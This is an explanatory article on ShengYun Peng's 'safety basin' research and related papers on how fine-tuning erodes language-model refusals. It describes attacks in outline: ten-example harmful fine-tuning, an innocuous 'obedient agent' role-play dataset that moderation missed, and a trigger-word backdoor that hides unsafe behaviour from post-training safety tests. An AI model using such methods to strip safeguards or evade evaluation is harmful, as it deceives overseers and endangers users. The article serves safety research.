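# ShengYun Peng on the safety basin and the loss of language-model safety during fine-tuning

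## Who is ShengYun Peng, and what problem does this research address?

ShengYun (Anthony) Peng is a computer scientist who, as a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has studied how language models lose their safety training. Developers train these models to refuse requests for things like phishing emails or bomb-making instructions. A model can lose this safety training when someone trains it further for their own purposes, even if they mean no harm. Ten new examples can be enough. In two papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in 2024 and 2025, Peng and his co-authors first measured how much a model can change before it stops refusing such requests, then changed the further training so that models keep more of their refusals.

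### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this using numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the text in the training data more probable.

A language model's first and longest round of training uses text from the web, some of it toxic, and gives the model no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers therefore add safety alignment, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. They give the model sample answers to imitate, or collect human ratings of its answers and train it to produce the kind that people rate highly. Refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model can do, so anything that changes the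 weights may also change the refusals.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, changing its weights. Businesses use it to adapt a general model to their own product. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, because the developer has published its weights. To fine-tune a closed model, the customer uploads a dataset and the developer runs the training.

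Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, put the operation in one line. Each training example i has a system prompt s, a user's message u and a desired answer a. (A system prompt is text that the operator of a chatbot places ahead of the conversation to set its role and rules.) Starting from the aligned weights θ, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

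Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

In words, fine-tuning makes the desired answers as probable as it can, given the prompts. No term in the sum represents safety, so if the desired answers are working malware, fine-tuning makes working malware more probable. Even if the answers are harmless, the change Δθ may still disturb whatever made the model refuse. Of Peng's two papers, the first uses the safety basin to describe which changes Δθ leave the refusals intact, and the later one introduces STAR-DSS, a training method that changes the sum.

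As a second line of defence, operators can run guardrail models, which are separate models that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Peng was fourth of seven authors on *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023), which used a second instance of an ordinary chat model as the filter. When asked whether an answer was harmful, this second instance caught at least 96% of the harmful answers in a small test. Such a filter protects users only if the operator runs it, and anyone with their own copy of the weights can leave it out.

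Researchers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that a model fails to refuse. A lower rate indicates a safer model. The rate depends on which requests the testers choose and on what judges the answers (now mostly another language model), so rates from different papers can rarely be compared precisely.

### Ten examples

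In 2023 Qi and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affected two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They took ten harmful requests with harmful answers from a public dataset, added a system prompt telling the model to always carry out users' instructions, and trained each model on the ten examples for five passes. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and the attack on Llama 2 took five updates of the weights.

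They then gave the models 330 other harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5. It is stricter than ASR because partly harmful answers do not count. The table shows the rate before and after several kinds of fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
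|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues kept each prompt the same before and after training, so the prompts alone cannot explain the rise.

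The "obedient agent" row is in some ways more worrying than the first, because its ten training conversations contain nothing harmful. In them, the model takes on the name of an absolutely obedient agent and promises to comply before answering innocent requests, such as one for something funny about cats. The same system prompt had no effect on the original models, which scored zero. After training on the ten conversations, both models answered most of the harmful requests. None of the moderation tools the team tried, including GPT-4, flagged any of the ten conversations, though GPT-4 had flagged all 100 of the openly harmful examples.

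Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets that a well-meaning developer might use. The damage to safety from fine-tuning on them was smaller, but it appeared in every case tested. On Alpaca, it generally grew when the team raised the learning rate (the size of each update) or computed each update from fewer examples. More passes over the data did not reliably increase the damage.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues tried mixing 100 examples of proper refusals into the 100 harmful ones. This lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 91.8% to 23.0%, which is still more than ten times the rate of the untouched model. They also found a way to evade safety tests run after fine-tuning. They attached three trigger words to each harmful training request and added 100 ordinary refusals. The resulting model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% in the standard test, but 63.3% when the requests included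 the trigger words.

Their explanations of the cause were more suggestions than findings. The model might forget its alignment as it learns something new, or being helpful might inherently conflict with being harmless. They also thought that current alignment methods make only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. These explanations don't establish how far the weights can move, or in which directions, before the model stops refusing harmful requests. Peng took up that question the following year.

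### Newer models

Both of those models are now old, but developers have not fixed the problem in open-weight models. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes a safer way of fine-tuning, first repeated the ten-example attack on three more recent models: Google's Gemma-2-2B, and two from Alibaba's Qwen family with 7 and 14 billion weights. It used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Gemma-2-2B ended with an ASR above 70% on all three sets of harmful requests. The largest model's refusals collapsed in the same way, which is evidence against the idea that bigger models keep their refusals better.

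In a broader test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. Most of the attacks were forms of fine-tuning, but one kind perturbed the model's internal representations while it was running. For each pairing of model and attack, they used a search program to try 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, provided that the model had lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. They needed that condition because an attack can damage a model so badly that it agrees to everything but is no use to a criminal, and counting refusals alone would make such an attack look successful.

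At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering or other attacks. StrongREJECT grades each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is, and the worst attack on each model produced an average score above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues also note that developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

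These are worst cases. A determined attacker with 40 attempts can remove the safeguards from any of these models, but this doesn't show that every ordinary fine-tuning job will. *RefusalGuard* more closely matches the 2023 experiment, but it covers few models. Neither paper tests the strongest closed models of late 2026, whose developers can inspect a customer's data and check the model after fine-tuning. Nobody can do either with open weights, and Hossain and colleagues estimate that the best open models are only several months behind the closed ones.

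### From civil engineering to model safety

Peng first studied civil engineering, at Tongji University in Shanghai from 2015 to 2020. His CV for those years includes work on a 3D printer for concrete and nearly three years in a disaster-reduction laboratory, where he developed a contactless way to monitor structures using a neural network for visual tracking. He also tracked objects in video for other student projects, in Shanghai and at the University of California, Los Angeles, and this work seems to have led him into computer science. He began a master's degree at Georgia Tech in January 2021 and a PhD there a year later.

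Peng's adviser is Polo Chau, a professor who runs a research group on machine learning and data visualisation. On his web page, Chau lists protecting AI models as one of the group's research areas, which covers attacks on speech recognition and object detection as well as the language-model papers. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, who co-wrote the 2023 fine-tuning study, is a co-author of both of Peng's main safety papers. Peng interned at Intel in the summer of 2022, working on a project of the US defence research agency DARPA about AI systems that resist deception. He has since worked with IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the payroll company ADP through internships and collaborations.

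The work at Intel was about image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that a classifier mislabels. The usual defence is to generate such images during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much the network's design affects robustness to these images when the training stays the same. Such a network has several stages, each with a depth (its number of blocks) and a width (the number of channels in each block). Peng and colleagues divided each stage's width by its depth and averaged the ratios over all stages except the last. The most robust networks had an average between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50, a standard design, has an average of 32, so it is too wide and too shallow.

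In the first layers, overlapping windows that shrink the image gradually worked better than cutting it into separate patches. It also helped to add a "squeeze and excitation" unit, which turns channels up or down depending on the image, to each residual block (a few layers with a shortcut that carries the input past them). Within these blocks, SiLU, a smooth activation function, worked better than the more common ReLU, which has a sharp corner. With all these changes, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, rose from 34.96% to 44.14%. Two larger networks gained 6.5 and 6.9 percentage points. On the smaller datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Peng and colleagues summarize the gain as 1 to 3 points, though their individual results range from 0.2 to 3.5. The work won a best poster award at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2023.

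A year later Peng was fifth of eight authors on *LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a tool for tracing a model's output back to its training data. It estimates how the probability of a generated passage would change if one training example had counted for more during fine-tuning. It computes this from gradients, which show how each example changes the model's weights. Because the order of the examples distorts the estimate, the researchers reshuffle the data during training, save copies of the model along the way and take the median score across them. The tool lists the examples that it estimates most raised or lowered the passage's probability, together with keywords and a histogram of all the scores. A second view shows two passages side by side.

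Lee and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. One sometimes blamed the 2023 Hawaii wildfires on "directed-energy weapons", and the tool pointed to a social media post that spread this conspiracy theory. In the other case, a teacher uses the tool to check where the model's definition of a stock market term came from. Both cases illustrate the tool's use with invented users and don't measure how often it finds the right training example.

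On April 29, 2026, Peng presented his dissertation research, "Safety Alignment of Generative Foundation Models", in Georgia Tech's *HotCSE Seminar* (2026). He was still a PhD candidate, and his CV lists neither a completion date for the doctorate nor a later employer. The abstract lists jailbreaks, needless refusals of harmless questions and the loss of safety under attack as gaps in current models, and it divides the dissertation into three parts. The first, "Understanding and shaping the safety landscape of LLMs", matches the two NeurIPS papers and starts from a simple experiment, which pushes an aligned model's weights in a random direction to see when the model stops refusing harmful requests. Another part is about building safety into models that reason step by step and act as agents. The part closest to his early work on classifiers is about safety and robustness in models that take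 in images as well as text.

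## What is the safety basin, and how is it measured?

The safety basin is the region around an aligned model's weights in which random changes leave its safety almost unchanged. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found one around each of the four open-weight chat models they examined. They had some reason to expect otherwise, because if fine-tuning on ten examples can undo a model's alignment, any small change to its weights might do the same.

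### Moving the weights

The model's weights θ can be written as one long list of numbers. The measurement starts with a random direction d, a list of the same length with every number drawn from a normal distribution. Adding a multiple of d to θ changes all the weights at once, raising some and lowering others.

Layers differ in the size of their weights, so the same nudge could be trivial for one layer and ruinous for another. Peng and colleagues therefore rescale the direction layer by layer. They divide each layer's part of d by its own length, then multiply it by the length of that layer's weights (the length ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers):

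d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

After this step, a given α represents the same relative change in every layer and every model. At α = 0.1, each layer's weights have moved by a tenth of their norm.

The researchers then build the model with the shifted weights, give it harmful requests and record how safe it is:

f(α) = S(θ + αd̂)

S can be any measure that goes down as a model gets safer, and here it is the ASR. The requests are the first 80 of the 520 in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A program searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. Peng and colleagues chose this method because it is fast and because Qi and colleagues had found that its results agreed closely with GPT-4's judgments. The model always outputs its most probable next token, so its answers don't vary by chance. Repeating the test in 20 steps between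 α = −0.5 and α = 0.5 gives a curve called the model's safety landscape. Negative values of α mean moving in the opposite direction along the same line.

Adding a second random direction, with its own amount β, turns the curve into a surface. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the second doesn't need to be adjusted to make it so. Plotting a surface requires testing about 400 altered models, compared with about 20 for a curve, and Peng and colleagues mostly used curves.

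### A flat floor with a steep edge

Peng and colleagues saw the first hint of a basin when they measured ASR along a straight line from the original Llama 2, which has had no safety training, to its chat version and a little beyond. The chat model was far safer, as expected, but the models close to it on the line were just as safe. This led the team to try random directions.

They did so for Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model built on the original Llama 2. In all four, the ASR stayed near its starting value for some distance and then rose sharply, in their words "as steep as a step function". The measurements are 0.05 apart, so the plots locate the edge only to within that distance. The basins differed in depth and width. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion version, and Peng and colleagues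 suggest on this basis that future training might aim for wider basins.

### Unsafe or broken?

A high ASR in this experiment could mean that the altered model still writes well but no longer refuses, or that it is so damaged that it writes nonsense. Nonsense contains no refusal phrases, so the keyword program counts it as a successful attack.

Peng and colleagues published answers from Llama-2-7B-chat at five points along one random direction, for an easy arithmetic question and a request for a tutorial on creating and distributing viruses.

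| α | Arithmetic question | Virus tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct | Complies |
| 0 | Correct | Refuses |
| 0.25 | Wrongly complains of missing information | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

The basin is asymmetric. At −0.25, the model can still do the sum but no longer refuses, while at 0.25, it still refuses but is worse at arithmetic. The model is useless at either end.

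The team measured perplexity on 80 ordinary chat prompts to find where the model starts producing nonsense. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It stayed low until α passed about 0.4 in either direction, so the model is fluent but unsafe between the edge of the basin and that point.

They also replaced the keyword program with Llama Guard 2, a guardrail model from Meta, and repeated the test on the requests that Qi and colleagues had built from companies' usage policies. Every combination produced a similar basin. This is better evidence than the keyword count alone, because a guardrail model classifies an answer by its content, not just by whether it contains an apology.

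I would still not read "unsafe" too strongly here.

The virus tutorial at −0.25 begins with advice to identify the needs of "the person or organization you are trying to help". The response is fluent and compliant but would be of little use to a criminal. These checks all used Llama 2, so it remains unclear how much of the high ASR in the other three models comes from nonsense output.

### One number for the basin

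To compare models, Peng and colleagues reduce each landscape to a score called VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation":

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α, β, …)], α ~ U(−a, a), β ~ U(−b, b), …, subject to S < S_max

E means the average, and U(−a, a) means that α is equally likely to take any value between −a and a. S_max is the worst possible value of S, which is 100 for ASR. The quantity in brackets is therefore the percentage of harmful requests that an altered model still refuses. Peng and colleagues set a and b to 0.5 because they found the models completely broken beyond that. The score depends somewhat on which random direction they draw, so they tried eight directions on Llama 2. The average of three was close to the average of all eight, so they used three from then on.

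| Model | ASR of the unaltered model | VISAGE, one direction at a time | VISAGE, two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.38% | 90.40 | 77.83 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.19% | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.04 | 68.87 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.37 | 64.45 |

The unaltered models are nearly indistinguishable by ASR, while VISAGE separates them, and the order is the same with one direction or two. (Another table in the paper gives Vicuna's score as 73.26. That is Llama 2's score for two directions, so it is probably a copying error.)

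The condition S < S_max at the end of the formula strongly affects what VISAGE measures. Suppose a model has an ASR of 0 everywhere inside its basin and 100 everywhere outside. Outside the basin S equals S_max, so the condition removes those points from the average. Each remaining point contributes 100, so VISAGE is 100 whether the basin extends to α = ±0.4 or stops at ±0.05. A plain average over the whole range would give 80 for the wide basin and 10 for the narrow one.

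The published scores fit this reading. Llama 2 writes gibberish beyond about ±0.4, and those points make up a fifth of the range. If they counted as zeros, its score could hardly be above 80, but it is 85.32.

The condition can have odd effects on real landscapes, which are less tidy than the toy case. With 80 requests, a model that refuses only one has an ASR of 98.75, so that point stays in the average. If a model has an ASR of 0 over the first half of the range and 98.75 over the second half, its VISAGE is about 51. If it then stops refusing that last request, the second half drops out of the average and VISAGE rises to 100, even though the model has become slightly less safe.

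In their conference slides, Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as the "average depth of the safety basin", and in the paper they propose width and smoothness as further measures. Depth is a fair description, though "volumetric" in the name suggests that width counts too. Width is also the more natural measure of how far a model can move before it stops refusing. The team nevertheless offers VISAGE as a predictor of the risk from fine-tuning, and that claim needs to be tested separately.

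### System prompts and jailbreaks

Changing the system prompt can change a model's safety landscape even though its weights stay the same. Peng and colleagues measured VISAGE for six models under several system prompts. One was a role-play prompt that gives the model the same "obedient agent" role that Qi and colleagues used. Another was Llama 2's default prompt, which tells the model to be helpful but to avoid harmful content. They also tested optimized prompts from other researchers, who had a program adjust the wording for a particular model.

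| Model | No prompt | Own default | Llama 2's prompt | Optimized | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.68 | 85.32 | 85.32 | – | 86.56 |
| Llama 3 | 81.10 | – | 90.40 | – | 78.40 |
| Vicuna v1.3 | 56.13 | 82.03 | 80.18 | – | 77.13 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 73.56 | 77.37 | 81.62 | – | 81.61 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 20.78 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 86.24 | 52.65 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 64.90 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.53 | 75.54 |

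Removing the default prompt lowered the score of every model that had one. The drop ranged from under 4 points for the newer Vicuna to more than 53 for the older Mistral. A role-play prompt usually lowered scores less than having no prompt, and it slightly raised the scores of Llama 2 and the newer Vicuna.

All six models score higher with Llama 2's prompt than with no prompt. Peng and colleagues conclude that the prompt "universally enhances safety across models", but their own table shows that this is false against the baseline they chose, each model's default. Compared with that baseline, Mistral v0.2 falls from 82.04 to 73.69 and Vicuna v1.3 from 82.03 to 80.18.

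The optimized prompt also lowered the score of Mistral v0.2, to 75.53. The prompt's wording may have contributed. It is nearly identical to Llama 2's prompt, except that the instruction that answers "should not include" harmful content now reads "should have include".

With no system prompt, the unaltered Vicuna model is at an unusual position in its landscape, a peak of ASR, so some small random changes to its weights make it refuse more often. Peng and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's training rarely included conversations without a system prompt, which would have left its alignment poorly suited to that case.

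Jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get past a model's refusals, are also sensitive to small changes in the weights. Some slightly altered versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna resisted them much better than the originals did. The Llama 2 test used only six prompts, four of which worked on the unaltered model.

### Do other abilities have basins?

Peng and colleagues argue that the basin shape is "unique to the safety" of language models. They tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat with three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam: abstract algebra, high-school US history and US foreign policy. As they moved the weights along one random direction, accuracy changed gradually. Accuracy on foreign policy was slightly higher at α = 0.15 than at the original weights, and accuracy on algebra had a peak at 0.2.

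This is thin evidence for a general claim because it covers only one model, one direction and three subjects. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and all the accuracies in the plot lie between 20% and 60%. An accuracy that starts so close to guessing can fall much less than ASR can rise, since ASR can go from 0 to 100.

Chen, Wei and colleagues later found basins for other abilities too, in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025; ICLR 2026). They tested newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, measuring general knowledge with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K, coding with HumanEval and safety with AdvBench. Each ability held up under small random changes and collapsed under larger ones. These results independently confirm the safety basin but do not confirm the claim that only safety has one.

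Chen and colleagues add noise without scaling it to each layer, so their distances are numerically much smaller than Peng's and not directly comparable. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score stayed perfect up to a distance of 0.001. Its mathematics score stayed at 84% and its general knowledge score at 76% up to 0.0015, so safety was no more stable than they were. Its coding score declined earlier and more gradually, from 88% to 74% at 0.004, before reaching zero at 0.006. The safety basin was about as wide as the general knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral.

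Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring methods. They say that Peng's team used log-likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the right answer, which changes smoothly as the weights move. In their own tests, they have the model write an answer and mark it right or wrong. A model can still give the same answer after becoming much less confident in it, so a smooth decline in probability can appear as a score that stays flat and then changes abruptly. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood, its landscape was smooth as well.

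That can't be the whole explanation, because Peng and colleagues plotted accuracy, which also counts answers as right or wrong. The choice of model may matter too. In the Qwen2.5 family, Chen and colleagues found barely any basin at 0.5 billion weights, a clear one at 7 billion and one nearly twice as wide at 32 billion. This result agrees with what Peng's team saw in the two sizes of Llama 2.

The scoring method records only whether a model refuses, so it doesn't show whether the safety basin is just the region where the changes are too small to alter the model's words. Chen and colleagues checked this by asking randomly altered copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database. The copies always chose their most probable token, so any difference in wording had to come from the altered weights. All of them refused, but their wording differed, and one offered advice on cybersecurity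 instead. The basin therefore includes models that write different sentences and still refuse.

All of these results are for random directions. Chen and colleagues also used an optimization program to find the worst direction, the one in which a change of a given length did the most damage. They found no basin in that direction. Even the smallest step they plotted destroyed every ability they measured in all three models.

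The two results are compatible because a model has billions of weights, which can change in an enormous number of directions. Nearly all of these directions are harmless over short distances, and a randomly chosen direction will almost never be close to one of the few harmful ones. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers explain adversarial examples in the same way, since most small changes to an image have no effect. A wide safety basin therefore protects a model against random changes to its weights, but a deliberately chosen change can move the model out of the basin in a very short step.

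## What does the safety basin explain about fine-tuning?

The training data determine the direction in which fine-tuning moves a model's weights. That direction isn't random, and it usually isn't the most harmful one either. Peng and colleagues argue that harmful fine-tuning undoes alignment by "dragging the model away from the safety basin", and that a model stays safe as long as training keeps it inside the basin. Their experiments are consistent with this account, but also with simpler ones.

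### Harmful examples, with and without safe ones

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 on 10, 50 or 100 of the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues had used. It updated all the weights for five epochs (passes over the data), using each model's usual system prompt. In another run, the team mixed the 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones from another group's dataset and trained for ten epochs. The table shows the ASR on all 520 AdvBench requests.

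| Model | Before | 10 harmful | 50 harmful | 100 harmful | 100 harmful + 100 safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% | 1.3% |

Ten harmful examples caused most of the loss of safety, and the 100 safe examples prevented it. Llama 2 refused as often as it had before fine-tuning, and Vicuna refused slightly more often. But safe examples only partly restored GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals when Qi and colleagues tried the same remedy.

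### Plotting the path of training

To follow the training, Peng and colleagues saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each epoch. They then had to reduce billions of dimensions to one or two that they could plot. They chose the line from the original weights θ₀ to the final weights θ_T. Projecting a checkpoint θₖ onto this line gives its position:

tₖ = (θₖ − θ₀) · (θ_T − θ₀) / ‖θ_T − θ₀‖²

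The original model is at 0 on the first axis and the final model is at 1. For the published plot, the team added a second axis based on the model trained on the mixture and measured ASR across the plane. "Dragging" describes how the checkpoints from the harmful run start in the low-ASR area around the original Llama 2, move further away with each epoch, and end where ASR is high. The model trained on the mixture stays in the low-ASR area.

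Some of this picture follows from how the team drew it. Both ends of the harmful path lie exactly on the plane, and the team already knew that one end was safe and the other was not, so ASR had to rise somewhere in between. The intermediate checkpoints may not lie on the plane, so the ASR plotted beneath each one is that of a nearby model on the plane and may differ from the checkpoint's own.

The basin also doesn't yet explain why the mixed run was safe. Saying that the model stayed inside the basin mostly restates that its ASR stayed low. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable, and half of those answers were now safe. The basin would explain more if researchers could locate its edge beforehand, then show that the harmful run crossed it and the mixed run did not.

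A reader can't mark the fine-tuned model's distance on the random-direction plot because the two kinds of plot use different distance scales, and Peng and colleagues don't give a conversion. In a random direction, distance is relative to the size of each layer's weights. On the line between two models, a distance of 1 is the full change in weights from that training run, whatever its size.

### Does VISAGE predict the damage?

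Peng and colleagues present VISAGE, their score for the basin's average depth, as a way to measure the risk of fine-tuning in advance, regardless of the training data. Their evidence is that Llama 2 has a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna and a lower attack success rate after each of the three harmful fine-tuning runs.

This is a weak test because, with only two models, a meaningless score would get the order right half the time. The ASRs differ by 4.0 points after ten examples and by only 1.3 points after 100, which is seven requests out of 520. Ranking the models by their original ASRs, 0.2% and 2.5%, gives the same order, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer VISAGE to a plain safety test. The gap between the scores is also probably 8 points rather than the 12 in the fine-tuning table, because Vicuna's score there appears to contain a copying error.

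Chance may also explain the small differences in ASR. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost, and that the uncertainty of the safety tests themselves is unknown. Peng and colleagues report one figure for each setting.

They also calculated VISAGE for Llama 3 and Mistral but didn't fine-tune either model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later fine-tuned several models, including Llama 3, in *AsFT*, though not to test VISAGE. They used 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Afterwards, 17.6% of Llama 2's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 73.6% of Llama 3's. VISAGE ranks the two models in the opposite order, whether they have Llama 2's system prompt or none. Unlike Peng's, this training used LoRA and mostly harmless data, but VISAGE is supposed to work without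 assumptions about the data. I think this is evidence against VISAGE, though it comes from only one pair of models.

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) calculated VISAGE for four fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. One was trained with ordinary LoRA, and the others used different methods of protecting or restoring safety.

| Version | VISAGE | Harmful response rate |
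|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 21.1 | 24.7% |
| Vaccine | 28.8 | 19.3% |
| SaLoRA | 32.1 | 3.4% |
| Bach and colleagues' method | 56.1 | 1.5% |

VISAGE and the harmful response rate rank the versions in the same order, but this doesn't test whether VISAGE can predict the outcome of fine-tuning, because the team measured it afterward. Some agreement is also built in, since a model that already answers many harmful requests has a shallower basin at its centre. The sizes of the differences don't match well. From Vaccine to SaLoRA, the harmful response rate falls by 16 points while VISAGE rises by only 3.

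A proper test would score many models before fine-tuning, fine-tune them all in the same way several times, and check whether VISAGE predicts the loss of safety better than the original attack success rate (ASR) does.

### Training is not a random direction

There is also a geometric reason to doubt that VISAGE can predict the effects of fine-tuning. VISAGE averages over random directions, but a random direction is "nearly orthogonal", or perpendicular, to the path of training. Peng and colleagues give this as their reason for not projecting their checkpoints onto a random direction.

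The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in n dimensions, its average size is about

√(2/(πn))

If researchers move a model with 7 billion weights one unit in a random direction, they typically move it only about 0.00001 units along any fixed direction, such as the path of training. Safety can therefore stay flat in every random direction they try and still collapse along that path.

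Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. Suppose safety is sensitive to movement in only d of the n directions. On average, a random step has only d/n of its squared length in those directions, so it does almost no harm in a large model. Ordinary fine-tuning would also be almost harmless if it behaved like a random step, but it often damages safety, so the direction of training must matter.

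One possibility is that training moves towards the sensitive directions from the first step. Springer and colleagues concentrate on a less obvious one, in which the first step avoids them but later steps turn towards them. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights θ*, the path after a short training time t is approximately

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + (t²/2) (∇g) g

The first term is a straight line in the initial direction, and the second is the bend caused by the curvature of the loss. If only the bend has a component along the sensitive directions, the model moves along them in proportion to t². The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴. It is tiny at first and then increases quickly, which could look like a sudden fall over an edge.

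The proof assumes the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues didn't measure this in real models because it required too much computation. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions, and they scored how much each fine-tuning run's weight change overlapped with them. For two small models, the overlap score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones when training changed all the weights, but it didn't clearly do so for LoRA. Unlike VISAGE, the score measures the direction training actually took, so it requires the weight change from a finished run.

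Other experiments support the distinction between random and selected changes. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding the weights that matter most for safety. Changing the 0.1% of Llama 3 8B's weights chosen by this method raised its ASR from 15.3% to 42.1%, while random changes had a negligible effect. But random changes aren't always harmless. In *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), both noise in the weights and quantization (storing numbers less precisely to save memory) raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

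Avoiding training examples that obviously conflict with safety doesn't solve the problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. In one model, this lowered the ASR after fine-tuning from 83.0% to 54.2%, but it stayed above 52% in every model they tested. Springer's argument would predict this, although the experiment doesn't show that a bend in the path caused it.

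### Learning rate, batch size and distance

How far the weights move does matter to some extent. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that badly chosen training settings cause much of the safety loss on harmless data. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Dolly, a public instruction dataset, using Qi and colleagues' default settings, the model's attack success rate on AdvBench rose to 15.96%.

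The team then varied the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples used for each update) and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches for each update and so works much like a larger batch. With the best settings, the ASR was 4.62%, and the model's score for ordinary conversation rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. The team trained for more epochs when learning was slower, so the safer models hadn't simply learned less.

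This agrees with an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, its harmfulness rate was 46.4% with the higher of two learning rates and batches of 16, but 15.8% with the lower learning rate and batches of 64.

Better settings reduced the damage but didn't remove it in every model. The ASR fell from 63.46% with the default settings to 13.27% after tuning for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3. The tuned Llama 2 also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, 74.76% compared with 80.48%.

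Kim and colleagues got lower ASRs by keeping a running average of the weights during training:

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ

This reduced Llama 2's ASR to 2.70%. They suggest that averaging retains safety knowledge from the original weights. But with η = 0.25, the value they recommend, each update cuts the original weights' share of the average to a quarter. After ten updates that share is about one in a million, so the formula as published doesn't support their explanation.

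They use Peng's basin to explain their results, writing that large, noisy updates "may easily pull the model out". In support, they found that models whose weights had moved further tended to have higher ASRs. But their own figures suggest that distance can't fully explain the loss of safety. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004. Across 7 billion weights, that is a total distance of 0.004 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 335. Their plot of fine-tuned models covers distances only up to about 6, with ASRs up to about 40%. They don't define the distance in that plot, but if it is ordinary straight-line distance, fine-tuning seriously damaged safety after moving the weights less than a fiftieth as far as the noise did.

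A penalty on distance alone also had little effect. It lowered the ASR from 15.96% to 14.42% after training on Dolly and made no difference after training on Alpaca.

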